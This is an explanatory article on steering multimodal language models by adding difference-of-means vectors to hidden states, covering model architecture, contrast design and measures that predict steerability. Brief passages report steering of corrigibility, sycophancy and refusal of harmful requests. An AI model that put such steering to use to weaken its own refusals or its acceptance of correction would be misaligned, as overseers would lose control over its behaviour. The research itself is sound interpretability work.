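# Using class geometry in representation space to steer multimodal language models

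## What a multimodal model represents and what steering changes

A multimodal large language model (multimodal LLM) is a language model that also takes images, video or audio as input. It converts each piece of an image or word into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and computes its answer from these vectors. Inputs that share a property, such as photographs of dogs or requests for dangerous instructions, form a class, and their vectors often lie close together. Class geometry describes where each class's vectors lie, how widely they spread and how far they are from those of other classes.

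Activation steering uses that geometry. A researcher computes the vector from the middle of one group to the middle of another, then adds it to the model's internal vectors while the model produces an answer. If the method works, the output shifts from what suits the first group towards what suits the second. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) tried this on LLaVA-NeXT, an open multimodal LLM with about 7 billion parameters. When they gave the model a photograph of hay bales on a farm and added a vector pointing towards the class "pizza", it described a picnic. The scene was still outdoors, so the vector had changed only part of the description.

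### From a picture to the next word

To answer "What animal is this?" about a photograph of a dog on a beach, most multimodal LLMs use three components: a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The vision encoder, a network usually trained beforehand on images and their captions, cuts the picture into small squares called patches and produces a vector for each. In Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, the encoder cuts a picture of 896 × 896 pixels into a grid of 64 × 64 patches, producing 4,096 vectors. The model then averages neighbouring vectors until 256 remain, as *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes.

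The connector converts these vectors to the length and format that the language model takes. In Gemma 3 the connector is a single matrix multiplication. In Qwen3-VL, an open model family from Alibaba, it is a small two-layer network that also merges each 2 × 2 block of encoder vectors into one. *GroundAnything* (2026) describes a similar design that turns four encoder vectors of 1,024 numbers each into one vector of 2,560 numbers. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) trained a small connector of 50 million parameters between an existing vision encoder and two large text-only models, GLM 5.2 and 5.3. The text models gained some visual abilities even though their weights stayed fixed. Image vectors can therefore enter a space shaped by text alone, though they tend to occupy their own region of it, a tendency known as the modality gap.

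Meanwhile the language model splits the question into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each. It now has one sequence, with 256 image tokens followed by perhaps ten text tokens, and it passes this sequence through a stack of layers. The vector that the model holds for one token at one layer is a hidden state, also called an activation. Each layer computes an update and adds it to what was there before:

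h(next layer) = h(this layer) + update

The update for a token also depends on the hidden states of other tokens, usually those earlier in the sequence. Papers often call the running series of hidden states the residual stream. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B has 36 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each. A picture and question of the size above therefore produce more than 9,500 hidden states, and getting one vector per input requires choosing which of them to use.

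Attention heads move information between tokens. Qwen3-VL-8B has 32 in every layer, working in parallel. For each token, a head assigns weights to the tokens it can draw on and outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from their hidden states. The layer combines the outputs of all its heads into one vector and adds it to the token's hidden state. A feedforward network then processes each token separately. Steering can therefore act on a whole hidden state or on the output of a single head.

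The model chooses its next word from the last token's hidden state after the final layer. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) points out that information about the dog in the image tokens can affect the answer only if attention carries it to that last token. Rajaram and colleagues looked for the depth at which this transfer happens in LLaVA-NeXT by replacing the hidden states of all image tokens with zeros, one layer at a time. This wrecked the model's descriptions in early layers but made almost no difference after layer 12. Layer 12 is a rough boundary, since their score measured how coherent the descriptions were rather than how accurate, but a vector added to image tokens well after it is probably too late to affect the answer.

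Not every model fits this outline. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that takes features from three depths of its encoder and adds them to the hidden states of the first three language-model layers, so image information is still entering after the language model has begun processing the sequence. Google's Gemma 4 12B has no separate encoder. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a single matrix that turns patches of 48 × 48 pixels directly into language-model vectors. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) presents evidence that the early-to-middle layers then do the encoder's work, with the output depending strongly on image tokens through layer 22. Most models still use a pretrained encoder, and Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, found that encoder-free models answered visual questions less well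 at equal training compute. With either design, the right layer for steering has to be measured in each model.

### Centroids and the steering formula

A class is a set of inputs that a researcher labels as sharing some property. For each input the researcher records one vector at a chosen layer, for instance the last token's hidden state or, as Rajaram and colleagues did, the average over all image tokens. The mean of these vectors across the class is its centroid, written μ. With two classes A and B, the difference-of-means vector is

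v = μ(A) − μ(B)

and the basic steering intervention is

h′ = h + αv

where h is a hidden state, h′ is its replacement and α is the steering strength. The model then carries on through its remaining layers from h′. Once v serves this purpose it is a steering vector.

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers. Two beach photographs have the vectors (4, 1) and (6, 3), so the beach centroid is (5, 2). Two street photographs have the vectors (1, 5) and (3, 7), so the street centroid is (2, 6). The vector from street to beach is (3, −4). Adding α times this vector moves a new street photograph at (2, 5) to (3.5, 3) with α = 0.5 and to (5, 1) with α = 1. With α = 1, it lands one unit below the beach centroid, just as it began one unit below the street centroid, because adding the same vector to every input preserves the differences within a class. That may be why the picnic stayed outdoors. With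 α = 4, the photograph ends up at (14, −11), far from any vector the model produced without steering. A beach photograph at (5, 2), steered with α = 1, moves to (8, −2), past the class it already belonged to.

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with two more familiar ways of changing a model's behaviour. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training, while prompting changes the input. Steering changes the hidden states without changing the weights or the input, so it is easy to reverse by setting α to zero. It requires access to the hidden states, so researchers mostly work with models whose weights they can download.

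### Where steering vectors come from

Arithmetic on learned vectors is older than today's language models. In 2013 researchers working with word embeddings, which give each word one vector, found that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". By 2016 others had found directions in image generators that add a smile to a face. Early attempts to steer language models used a separate numerical optimisation to find each vector.

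In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) computed steering vectors by subtraction instead of searching for them, a method they called activation addition. They ran a text model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the second set of hidden states from the first, and added the rescaled difference to the model's hidden states as it continued another prompt. When they added a wedding vector at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, a text model with 1.5 billion parameters, more than 90% of continuations turned to weddings, compared with about 2% without steering.

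But a single pair of prompts gives a noisy vector. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged the difference in activations over hundreds of pairs, each made from one multiple-choice question with two opposite answers. When the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat was asked whether it would accept changes to itself, adding the vector raised the average probability of the accepting answer from 0.57 to 0.83. A written instruction alone raised it to 0.79, and the two together raised it to 0.93. The same method had no useful effect on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, where the score went from 0.63 to 0.60.

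Steering was applied to multimodal models later than to text-only ones. *Learning to Steer* (Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues, 2025) traces the first work to 2024, when researchers used fixed directions in both the vision encoder and the language model to reduce mentions of objects that were not in the picture. In 2025, researchers began steering with mean differences for single visual concepts, such as "person" or "table". Parekh and colleagues still called the area largely underexplored that year, which is one reason so much of the evidence on steering comes from text-only models.

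### The linear representation hypothesis

Adding a vector is a sensible way to add a concept only if the model's own representations combine in roughly that way. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that they do. In the formulation that made the term popular, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give each feature of the input a direction W and a strength x, and write the hidden state as a sum:

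h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

The model would represent the dog photograph as some amount of "dog" plus some amount of "beach", and so on for every other concept it represents. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) later separated the property that concepts combine by addition from the property that a more intense concept is a longer vector in the same direction.

Substituting this sum into the definition of v shows why the difference of means is appealing. Every feature with the same average strength in both classes cancels, leaving each feature whose average differs, multiplied by that difference. If only "dog" differs, v is the dog direction, but if four other features differ as well, v contains all five.

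People disagree about how far the linear representation hypothesis holds, partly because they define it differently. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. Counterexamples such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, are evidence against the strong version. The weak version is hard to refute because no single counterexample contradicts it. The survey also gives a three-part definition from earlier work, in which examples of a concept share a subspace, a linear classifier can detect the concept, and adding a vector can change it. Steering requires the third property, and a classifier's success does not show that it holds.

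Ostermann and colleagues argue that steering does not require the full linear representation hypothesis, as long as the structure is approximately linear where researchers intervene. That seems right, but it has to be tested for each concept and layer because the architecture does not guarantee it. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a technical note, explains that although layers add their updates, each update is a non-linear function of the hidden state before it, so a vector added at layer 10 changes every later update in ways that no simple formula predicts.

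### Five assumptions

Steering with a difference-of-means vector rests on five assumptions, any of which can fail on its own.

1. The mean represents its class. In a household of two adults and two toddlers the average height may be 1.30 metres, and nobody in the house is that tall. A class made of two separate clusters likewise has its centroid in the empty space between them. Parekh and colleagues give a case from safety: the safe reply to a request for help with a crime is a refusal, whereas the safe reply to a question about investments is a suggestion to consult a professional. One average over both kinds of reply suits neither very well. Averaging over image tokens carries a related risk, since *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) classes about 40% of them as tokens with little meaning.

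2. The difference between the means reflects the intended property and not a confound, meaning something else that happens to differ between the classes. Someone who photographs every dog in the park and every cat on the sofa will get a "dog" vector with a good deal of grass in it. Panickssery and colleagues met this problem in text. Their examples ended in the letter A or B, and the hidden states always separated by letter; separation by behaviour appeared only about a third of the way through the layers.

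3. Later layers use that direction. Pushing up the needle of a fuel gauge puts no petrol in the tank, even though the needle is a reliable guide to how much is there. In LLaVA-NeXT, Rajaram and colleagues could read an image's class from its tokens with linear classifiers throughout the language model, yet steering those same tokens had less and less effect in deeper layers.

4. A straight move of the chosen size has a similar effect on all inputs and leaves the model working. A tablespoon of salt may be right for a large pot of soup, but it ruins a single bowl. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier work on text models in which one vector had the desired effect on some inputs and a weak or even reversed effect on others. Size matters too: Panickssery and colleagues had to limit their steering strength because larger values made the text worse. Part of the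 trouble may be that models store more features than they have dimensions, so that directions overlap and a push along one of them also moves the hidden state slightly along others.

5. A direction found on one kind of input holds for another. "Three streets north of the station" leads to the market in one town and into the river in the next. The assumption is tempting for multimodal models because contrasting sentences are much easier to collect than contrasting pictures. Rajaram and colleagues tested it by taking vectors for image classes from the corresponding words and adding them to image tokens. These vectors steered LLaVA-NeXT no better than random ones did, while vectors computed from images of the same kind of classes worked.

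## Collecting contrasting examples and computing a direction

The subtraction that produces a difference-of-means vector takes one line of code. Most of the effort goes into choosing the examples, because the vector captures confounds along with the intended property.

### Building the contrast

The examples are usually collected as matched pairs, two inputs that differ only in the target property. Such pairs are easy to make in text. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) had a language model list 100 subjects for each property and put every subject into a fixed template. This gave pairs such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad". Both sentences have the same subject, grammar and length, so these features cancel when one side is subtracted from the other.

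The pairing itself has no effect on the arithmetic, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages:

(1/N) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) = μ(A) − μ(B)

Braun (2025) notes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that the steering vector does not depend on which examples are paired together. Pairs help because they keep the two classes balanced, and more data cannot replace that balance. If 90% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs show grass, the vector includes an unwanted 0.7 times the "grass" direction, and adding photographs in the same proportions only makes the estimate of that component more precise. Matching also reduces noise because content that both partners share cancels exactly, whereas in unmatched sets it cancels only on average, and only with enough examples.

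*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) reports that changing a person's age in generated images also changed their apparent gender when the contrasting prompts for age were skewed. The paper's remedy was to ask the language model that writes the prompts for balanced pairs, and to use only the tokens that express the concept, not those for objects and background. A direction can pick up differences in length just as easily. Refusals tend to be shorter than helpful answers, so a vector from answers to refusals may also shorten the model's output.

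Changing one word in a template can turn a happy sentence into a sad one, but a photograph of a sad person usually differs from one of a happy person in face, room and lighting too. One solution is to edit a single photograph. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, used pairs that show an object in its normal colour and in a false one, such as a yellow and a blue banana. The colours vary from pair to pair, so averaging leaves whatever the false-colour pictures have in common. Presumably that is some sign that the picture contradicts expectation, which suited their aim of making models rely on the image, but it could also include traces of the editing. Zeng and colleagues edited a neutral picture towards each side of the contrast, so such traces should largely cancel.

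Researchers can also keep the image fixed and vary the text. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) puts a prompt before the image and changes only which object the prompt refers to. The vector is the difference between the hidden states at an object when the prompt refers to it and when it does not. *Referring Multiple Regions with Large Multimodal Models via Contextual Latent Steering* (2026) keeps both the image and the prompt fixed and changes only the response. The negative example is the model's own wrong description of a region, and the positive example is a corrected version written by a text-only language model. The vector could therefore also capture the second model's prose style. Because the image never changes, both designs yield directions for how a model uses an image and cannot yield a vector for "dog".

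Rajaram and colleagues used unmatched images to compute 50 vectors, each from a random pair of classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Many such labels already exist, but a vector from "hay" to "pizza" will probably also reflect tables and indoor light.

Some properties have no natural opposite. For these, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, subtract the mean of the whole dataset from the mean of the examples that show the property. If a share p of the dataset shows it, the overall mean is pμ(A) + (1 − p)μ(B), and so

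μ(A) − μ(all) = (1 − p)(μ(A) − μ(B))

The vector points in the same direction as before but is shorter, which a larger steering strength can make up for. Unlike matching, the shortcut does not protect against confounds.

### Which token to read

The last prompt token's hidden state depends on both the image and the question, so the same image gives different vectors under different questions. It also reflects the word the model is about to generate. If one class leads to "yes" and the other to "no", the computed direction will include the difference between those answers as well as the class difference that caused it.

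The first generated token is one position later. Its hidden state starts from the first word of the answer, so any systematic difference in how answers begin affects the direction, as the letters A and B did for Panickssery and colleagues. Researchers often supply this word themselves instead of having the model generate it. Venhoff and colleagues, working on text-only reasoning models, averaged over both kinds of position. For backtracking, for instance, they used the token just before the model changes its approach and the tokens in which it does so, up to ten in all.

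Averaging over the image tokens gives a vector that represents the picture rather than the answer. In models where each token can attend only to earlier ones, a question that follows the picture cannot affect this average. However, averaging dilutes an object's contribution with the background's. If a dog covers 16 of 256 image tokens, replacing it with a cat moves the average by only a sixteenth of the mean change in those 16 tokens. Using only the tokens at the object's position avoids this but requires knowing where the object is.

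Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested how much depends on position. They showed nine models a picture with a false colour and replaced some hidden states, at a layer part-way through the model, with those from the normal picture. Then they counted how often the answer switched from the colour in the picture to the usual one:

- Replacing the last token's state switched 0–1% of answers.
- Replacing all tokens' states switched 60–84%.
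- Replacing only the text tokens' states switched 0–2%.
- Replacing only the image tokens' states had almost the full effect in most models, though in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL it switched 57% against 82% for all tokens.

Steering followed the same pattern. Adding a vector to the last token alone did nothing, whereas adding one to every token at the best layer raised accuracy from 83.6% to 87.0% in InternVL2 and from 86.0% to 87.4% in LLaVA-1.5. These gains are small, and InternVL2's amounts to about ten of 293 pictures. The replacement result is much stronger, but it was shown only at the depth tested. In later layers, once attention has carried the visual information to the last token, that token becomes the natural place to read and to steer.

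### Seven prompt designs for one behaviour

Braun's experiment on the text-only Llama 2-7B-Chat compares seven ways of writing the contrast, which between them use two of these positions. The seven designs are every combination of one or more of three ingredients: a supplied answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. Braun read the hidden state at the supplied answer if there was one and at the last prompt token otherwise. For each of 36 behaviours, Braun used each design to compute a vector from 250 pairs, then tested the vector on 500 other questions.

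The vectors pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The largest differences were between designs with and without a supplied answer. Braun attributes this to a difference in computation between choosing an answer and continuing after one. Every design raised the average preference for the target answer, but the preference fell on 29% to 43% of questions, depending on the design. No design was consistently best, and behaviours that were easy to steer with one were mostly easy to steer with the others.

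Braun concludes that reliability depends on how the model represents a behaviour and hardly at all on the wording of the prompts. The evidence supports this for averages over a behaviour, at least in this one model and with multiple-choice questions. It is weaker for individual questions, because the questions that responded to steering often differed between prompt designs, and for some pairs of designs the correlation was negative. All tests used the same question format as the simplest design, which may have favoured that design.

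The experiment also gives an idea of how many pairs to collect. With the simplest design, 150 pairs were enough for most behaviours to reach a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs. With an instruction and no supplied answer, ten pairs were usually enough, but those vectors steered no better. Putting similar instructions in front of every question probably adds the effect of their shared wording to every difference. Averaging over more pairs doesn't remove that effect, so a vector can be very stable and still contain something other than the intended behaviour.

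### Finding concepts without labelled pairs

All these designs require someone to name the property first. In *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering* (2025), Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues instead use the model's hidden states to find the classes. They choose a word such as "person", collect one hidden state for each image whose caption contains it, and run k-means, which sorts the vectors into K groups, each around a centroid. They treat each centroid as a concept and interpret it by looking at the images that match it best and the words that the model's output matrix scores highest for it. One concept for "person" was associated with "ocean", "wave" and "surf".

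They first used these concepts to study fine-tuning. After training copies of LLaVA to emphasise places, colours or sentiments, they ran the original and a fine-tuned copy on the same inputs. Each input was thus its own matched partner. Averaging the change over all inputs in one group gives that concept's shift vector:

Δₖ = average of (fine-tuned state − original state) over group k

Adding Δₖ to the original centroid brought most concepts closer to their fine-tuned counterparts, measured by overlap in their top words. This worked better where the individual changes pointed the same way, with a correlation of 0.65 for the colour model. Word overlap tests only the representation, not whether the original model would write like the fine-tuned one.

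For steering, the same subtraction works inside a single model. A coarse vector runs from the mean of a general sample to the mean of a target set. A fine-grained vector runs from one k-means centroid to another. K concepts give K(K − 1) such vectors, many of them useless, so Khayatan and colleagues keep those that join neighbouring concepts or change answers the most. When they tried to remove gendered words from captions, the fine-grained vectors did better in all three models:

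| Model | Gendered captions | Made neutral, coarse | Made neutral, fine-grained |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 794 | 232 | 632 |
| Idefics2 | 815 | 237 | 315 |
| Qwen2-VL | 926 | 134 | 300 |

On questions about images, adding a vector from "yes" to "no" produced 828 more "no" answers. Accuracy on yes/no questions fell from 90.8% to 69.0%, as expected if the model now says "no" regardless of the correct answer, while accuracy on other questions fell by about two points. The vector from "white" to "black" was less selective. It added 441 "black" answers but removed only 98 "white" ones, so most of the new "black" answers seem to have replaced answers other than "white", as one would expect from adding the same vector to every input. These results are good evidence that a mean difference can change the model's answer. They are weak evidence that it changes how the model interprets the image,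 because the interventions took place at the last layer, where almost nothing remains except the conversion to word scores.

Their safety experiment cut the number of harmful requests that Qwen2-VL answered from 45 in 100 to 5. To build the contrast, they presented the same malicious content once as text and once as text with an image, because models refuse such content more reliably when it is text alone. The two sets therefore differ in modality as well as in safety, and either difference may account for part of the vector's effect.

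### When adding the difference is exact

Adding v = μ(A) − μ(B) to every hidden state in class B moves the class mean to μ(B) + v = μ(A). The covariance, which describes how widely the class spreads in each direction and how its coordinates vary together, stays the same because shifting all the points by the same vector does not change their positions relative to each other. The shifted class can therefore match A only if A and B already had the same shape.

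Conversely, if A is a copy of B shifted by a fixed vector c, then their means satisfy μ(A) = μ(B) + c. So c equals the difference of means v, and adding v to B reproduces A exactly. Adding v therefore maps B onto A if and only if the classes differ by a shift, and no other constant vector does.

Adding the difference in means to every point in B can match A's mean without matching its spread. Suppose B consists of −1 and 1, and A of 7 and 13. The means are 0 and 10, so the points in B move to 9 and 11, which have the same mean as A but a third of its spread. Even if the two classes matched perfectly, individual inputs could still be mismatched, since the representation of one smiling person's photograph may move to where another person's should be. Every input moves to its own partner only if aᵢ − bᵢ is the same for every pair.

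Even when the shapes differ, the move matches the class averages of any weighted sum r·h that a later part of the model computes from the hidden state h. After the move, the average of that sum over class B is r·μ(A), the same as its average over class A, for every r. A researcher can therefore match the averages of all the weighted sums the model uses without knowing which ones they are, but this also matches the averages of sums that track a confound.

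### Telling classes apart and moving between them

A linear probe is a classifier that assigns a weight to each coordinate of the hidden state. Its weights form a vector, and it is tempting to steer along it. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022), which deals with image classifiers, explains why this can go wrong: signals unrelated to the concept also influence the weights, because the classifier can use them to cancel noise. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) turns the regression around and predicts the hidden state z from the label t, minimising

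Σ ‖zᵢ − tᵢw − b‖²

With labels 0 and 1, the best b is the mean hidden state of class 0 and the best b + w is the mean of class 1, so w is the difference between the two means. This difference describes how hidden states change with the label, whereas probe weights describe how best to guess the label from a hidden state.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) makes the contrast explicit. If δ is the mean difference and C the covariance within the classes, LDA chooses the direction w = C⁻¹δ, which gives more weight to coordinates that vary little. It maximises the discriminability index d′, the distance between the class means along a line in units of the spread along that line:

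d′ = |w·δ| / √(wᵀCw)

Suppose δ = (2, 1) and both classes have covariance diag(4, 0.25), so the standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. The means lie one standard deviation apart on the first coordinate and two apart on the second. A classifier should rely mostly on the second, and LDA does:

w = (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4)

Along w, the numerator of d′ is 0.5 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 5 and the denominator is √(0.25 × 4 + 16 × 0.25) = √5, which gives d′ = 2.24. Along δ, the numerator is also 5 but the denominator is √(4 × 4 + 1 × 0.25) = 4.03, so d′ is only 1.24.

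The direction w is the best one for telling these classes apart, but it is a poor one for moving between them. The centroid of B starts at a distance of √5, or about 2.24, from the centroid of A. One full step along δ covers this distance exactly. Along w, the closest approach comes after a move of about (0.15, 1.23), which leaves a gap of (1.85, −0.23), with a length of about 1.86. That move closes only 17% of the distance, and going further along w widens the gap again.

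A researcher who checked the intervention with the same probe would report complete success despite the remaining gap, because that gap is at right angles to w and the moved centroid gets exactly the probe score of class A. Moving along w could still be preferable if later layers happened to compute the same weighted sum as the probe. It would then change that sum as much as a full step along δ, with a push a little over half as long and perhaps fewer side effects. Classification accuracy does not show whether later layers compute this sum, so that has to be tested by experiment.

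The two directions agree when the classes spread equally in all directions, because C⁻¹ then only rescales δ. Otherwise, LDA requires an estimate of C, which has more than eight million distinct entries for hidden states of 4,096 numbers. With only Braun's 1,000 examples per behaviour in that many dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate the classes perfectly, whatever the labels, and LDA separated even a behaviour that steered badly. A mean difference requires only 4,096 averages, which is a good practical reason to start with it.

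Gradient descent can also find a steering vector that produces a desired output. Braun describes early work in which researchers started with a random vector and adjusted it until adding it made GPT-2 produce a chosen sentence almost perfectly. This training accounts for how later layers process the added vector, which a difference of class means does not reflect. But it can find any direction that yields the target output, including one that leads far from the hidden states of real inputs. Braun tested only mean differences for steering, so the thesis does not show which kind of vector works better. If the training target is a set of hidden states instead of an output, both methods give the same vector, because the constant v that minimises Σ ‖bᵢ + v − aᵢ‖² is the difference of means.

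## Measuring how far apart the classes are and what that predicts

A difference of means can be computed for any two sets of examples, even two random halves of one class, so the vector alone doesn't show whether the classes are separated in representation space. To judge that, researchers compare the distance between the class centroids with how widely the examples scatter around them.

### Four measures of separation

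The separation ratio makes this comparison over all coordinates at once:

S = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖² / (tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the centroids of the classes to steer towards and away from, and Σ₊ and Σ₋ are their covariance matrices. The trace, tr, sums the variances of the individual coordinates, so tr Σ is the average squared distance of a class's examples from their centroid. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, call this ratio the signal-to-noise ratio. Researchers also use it to rank attention heads.

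The ratio does not account for the direction of the variance. Variance perpendicular to the line between the centroids counts as much as variance along it, although only variance along the line makes the classes overlap in that direction.

The discriminability index d′ leaves out everything except that line. Braun computes it on the difference-of-means line, which runs through both centroids, using the average of the two classes' variances there. As the LDA example showed, d′ can be low on this line and high on another. An identity links the two measures:

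S = ½ d′² × (share of the within-class variance that lies along the line)

Mean alignment requires matched pairs. It is the average cosine between the steering vector v and each pair's own difference:

c = (1/n) Σ cos(v, aᵢ − bᵢ)

If every pair differs in the same direction, c is 1, even if the classes are so broad that they overlap almost completely, because subtracting one partner from the other cancels the content they share. A cosine also doesn't depend on length, so a pair that hardly differs counts as much as one that differs a lot. The choice of partners affects c, but not the vector.

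Manifold capacity depends on the shape of the classes. The convex hull of a class is the smallest region without dents that contains all its points. N_crit is the smallest number of random dimensions onto which both hulls can be projected so that a flat boundary separates them with high probability. The capacity is 2/N_crit, so classes that need 10 dimensions have a capacity of 0.2, and classes that need 100 have a capacity of 0.02. The calculation doesn't use the steering vector, so a high capacity can come from a difference that the vector barely captures.

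None of the four can distinguish the intended property from a confound, which may well raise all of them.

### One useful dimension among 128

Suppose hidden states had 128 coordinates, each with a variance of 1 within both classes, and the centroids lay 4 units apart on one coordinate and level on all the others. Then d′ is 4. If the values follow a bell curve, a threshold halfway between the centroids puts about 98% of examples on the correct side. Yet the ratio is tiny:

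S = 4² / (128 + 128) = 0.0625

With 4,096 such coordinates, the same two classes would have a ratio of about 0.002. So no fixed threshold defines a high ratio, and comparing ratios between models of different widths is unreliable.

In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in models that take text, audio and images. They collected examples of five emotions and assigned each hidden state to the emotion with the nearest centroid. This was correct for only 24–40% of examples, compared with 20% for guessing, because one or two directions with very large variance dominated the distances. After whitening, which rescales and decorrelates the coordinates so that every direction has the same variance, the same method was correct more than 90% of the time.

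A low ratio on raw hidden states, like the one found before whitening, is only weak evidence that steering will fail. Wang and colleagues added a plain centroid-based vector for joy at four layers of Qwen2.5-Omni, a 7-billion-parameter model. The probability of joy that a separate classifier assigned to the model's text rose by 0.57 on average, whereas random vectors of the same size lowered it by 0.10.

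### What 16 examples per class can show

A high ratio can be just as misleading when there are few examples. Suppose both classes come from the same distribution, with covariance Σ, and a researcher draws n independent examples for each. The mean of n examples misses the true mean by a random error with covariance Σ/n. The errors of the two means are independent, so their variances add, and the squared distance between the sample means is on average

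tr Σ/n + tr Σ/n = 2 tr Σ/n

The denominator of the ratio is about 2 tr Σ, so the estimated ratio is about 1/n. With 16 examples per class, this is 0.0625, the same ratio as for the two well-separated classes above.

Computing d′ on the same examples doesn't reveal the problem. If two samples of 16 come from a single class with unit variance in each of 128 dimensions, the squared distance between their means is about 2 × 128/16 = 16, so the vector between the means is about 4 units long. Along that vector, the examples vary around their own sample means with a variance of about 1, so d′ is also about 4. Both numbers match those from the example with a real difference. Projecting new examples onto the vector would reveal the mistake, because their d′ would be close to 0.

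If there is a true ratio S, the estimate comes out at about S + 1/n. The same reasoning shows how well the computed vector v matches the true difference between the classes:

cos²(v, true difference) ≈ nS / (1 + nS)

For the classes 4 units apart, 16 examples each give an estimated ratio of 0.125 and a vector with a cosine of 0.71 to the correct direction. Reaching a cosine of 0.95 takes about 150 examples per class. Better-separated classes need fewer, which fits Braun's observation that vectors for easily steered behaviours stabilised sooner. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), a shorter paper from the same project, adds that vectors from 5 to 30 examples varied so much that differences between prompt designs could not be detected.

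Matched pairs reduce this error. If the two partners share a fraction r of their variance, the chance value of the ratio drops to (1 − r)/n, which is 1/160 for 16 pairs and r = 0.9. Mean alignment is also above zero by chance. Sixteen differences of equal length that point in unrelated directions have an average cosine of about 1/√16 = 0.25 with their mean, because each difference is part of that mean.

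A label-shuffling test estimates the chance value for the data at hand:

1. Compute the ratio with the true labels.
2. Shuffle the labels, keeping the class sizes the same, then recompute both centroids and the ratio. With matched pairs, flip a coin for each pair and swap its two labels on heads.
3. Repeat the shuffle 999 times.
4. Count the shuffles whose ratio is at least as high as the true one, add 1, and divide by 1,000. The result is the p-value.

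In the example with a real gap and 16 examples per class, the shuffled ratios would mostly fall between 0.05 and 0.08, so an observed 0.125 would stand out. Shuffling is safer than the 1/n formula because chance ratios vary much more when a few directions hold most of the variance. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, used shuffled labels similarly, to check that their classifiers for a robot-control model were not simply memorising.

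A small p-value is evidence that the classes differ, but it doesn't show what they differ in. With enough examples, even a trivial difference will produce a small p-value.

### A class on both sides of another

Suppose half of class A lies near −3 on some coordinate and half near +3, while class B lies around 0. Badly exposed photographs might be distributed like class A if a model represents brightness along a line, with dark pictures at one end, washed-out ones at the other and well-exposed ones in the middle.

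Both centroids are at 0, so the ratio is 0 and the steering vector has no length. In a real sample, the centroids would differ slightly by chance, and the vector would point in a largely arbitrary direction. Mean alignment would be low because differences of +3 and −3 cancel. Manifold capacity also fails because class B lies inside the convex hull of class A, so no flat boundary can separate them. Even so, anyone could tell the classes apart on a plot by their distance from the middle.

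A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each example by the most similar other examples, would detect this arrangement. No single vector can work for both dark and washed-out pictures, but sorting class A into clusters, as Khayatan and colleagues did with k-means, would give a usable vector for each.

### Does separation predict steering?

Bhattarai and Alhanai ran the broadest test of this question, on text-only models. They used six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and 38 multiple-choice datasets: 26 about personality and attitudes, seven about safety and five about truthfulness. For every dataset and layer, they computed the steering vector and the separation measures from half of the questions.

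They measured steerability on the other half. They added the vector at several strengths α and recorded the average difference between the two answers' logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. Steerability is the slope of that difference against α, so a high slope means that each extra unit of strength moves the model further towards the target answer.

Across all models, datasets and layers, the separation ratio correlated with steerability at r = 0.76, so a straight-line fit would account for about 58% of the variance in steerability. The table gives the correlation for each measure, including intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many independent ways the pair differences vary.

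| Measure | Range across the six models | After controlling for dataset | After controlling for layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation ratio | 0.69–0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Mean alignment | 0.63–0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47–0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16–0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Controlling for dataset, by subtracting each dataset's average, tests whether steering works better on a given dataset at layers where its classes are further apart. Controlling for layer compares datasets at the same depth. The ratio still predicts steering well under either control. Intrinsic dimension predicts almost nothing after controlling for layer, so it probably reflects depth more than the behaviour.

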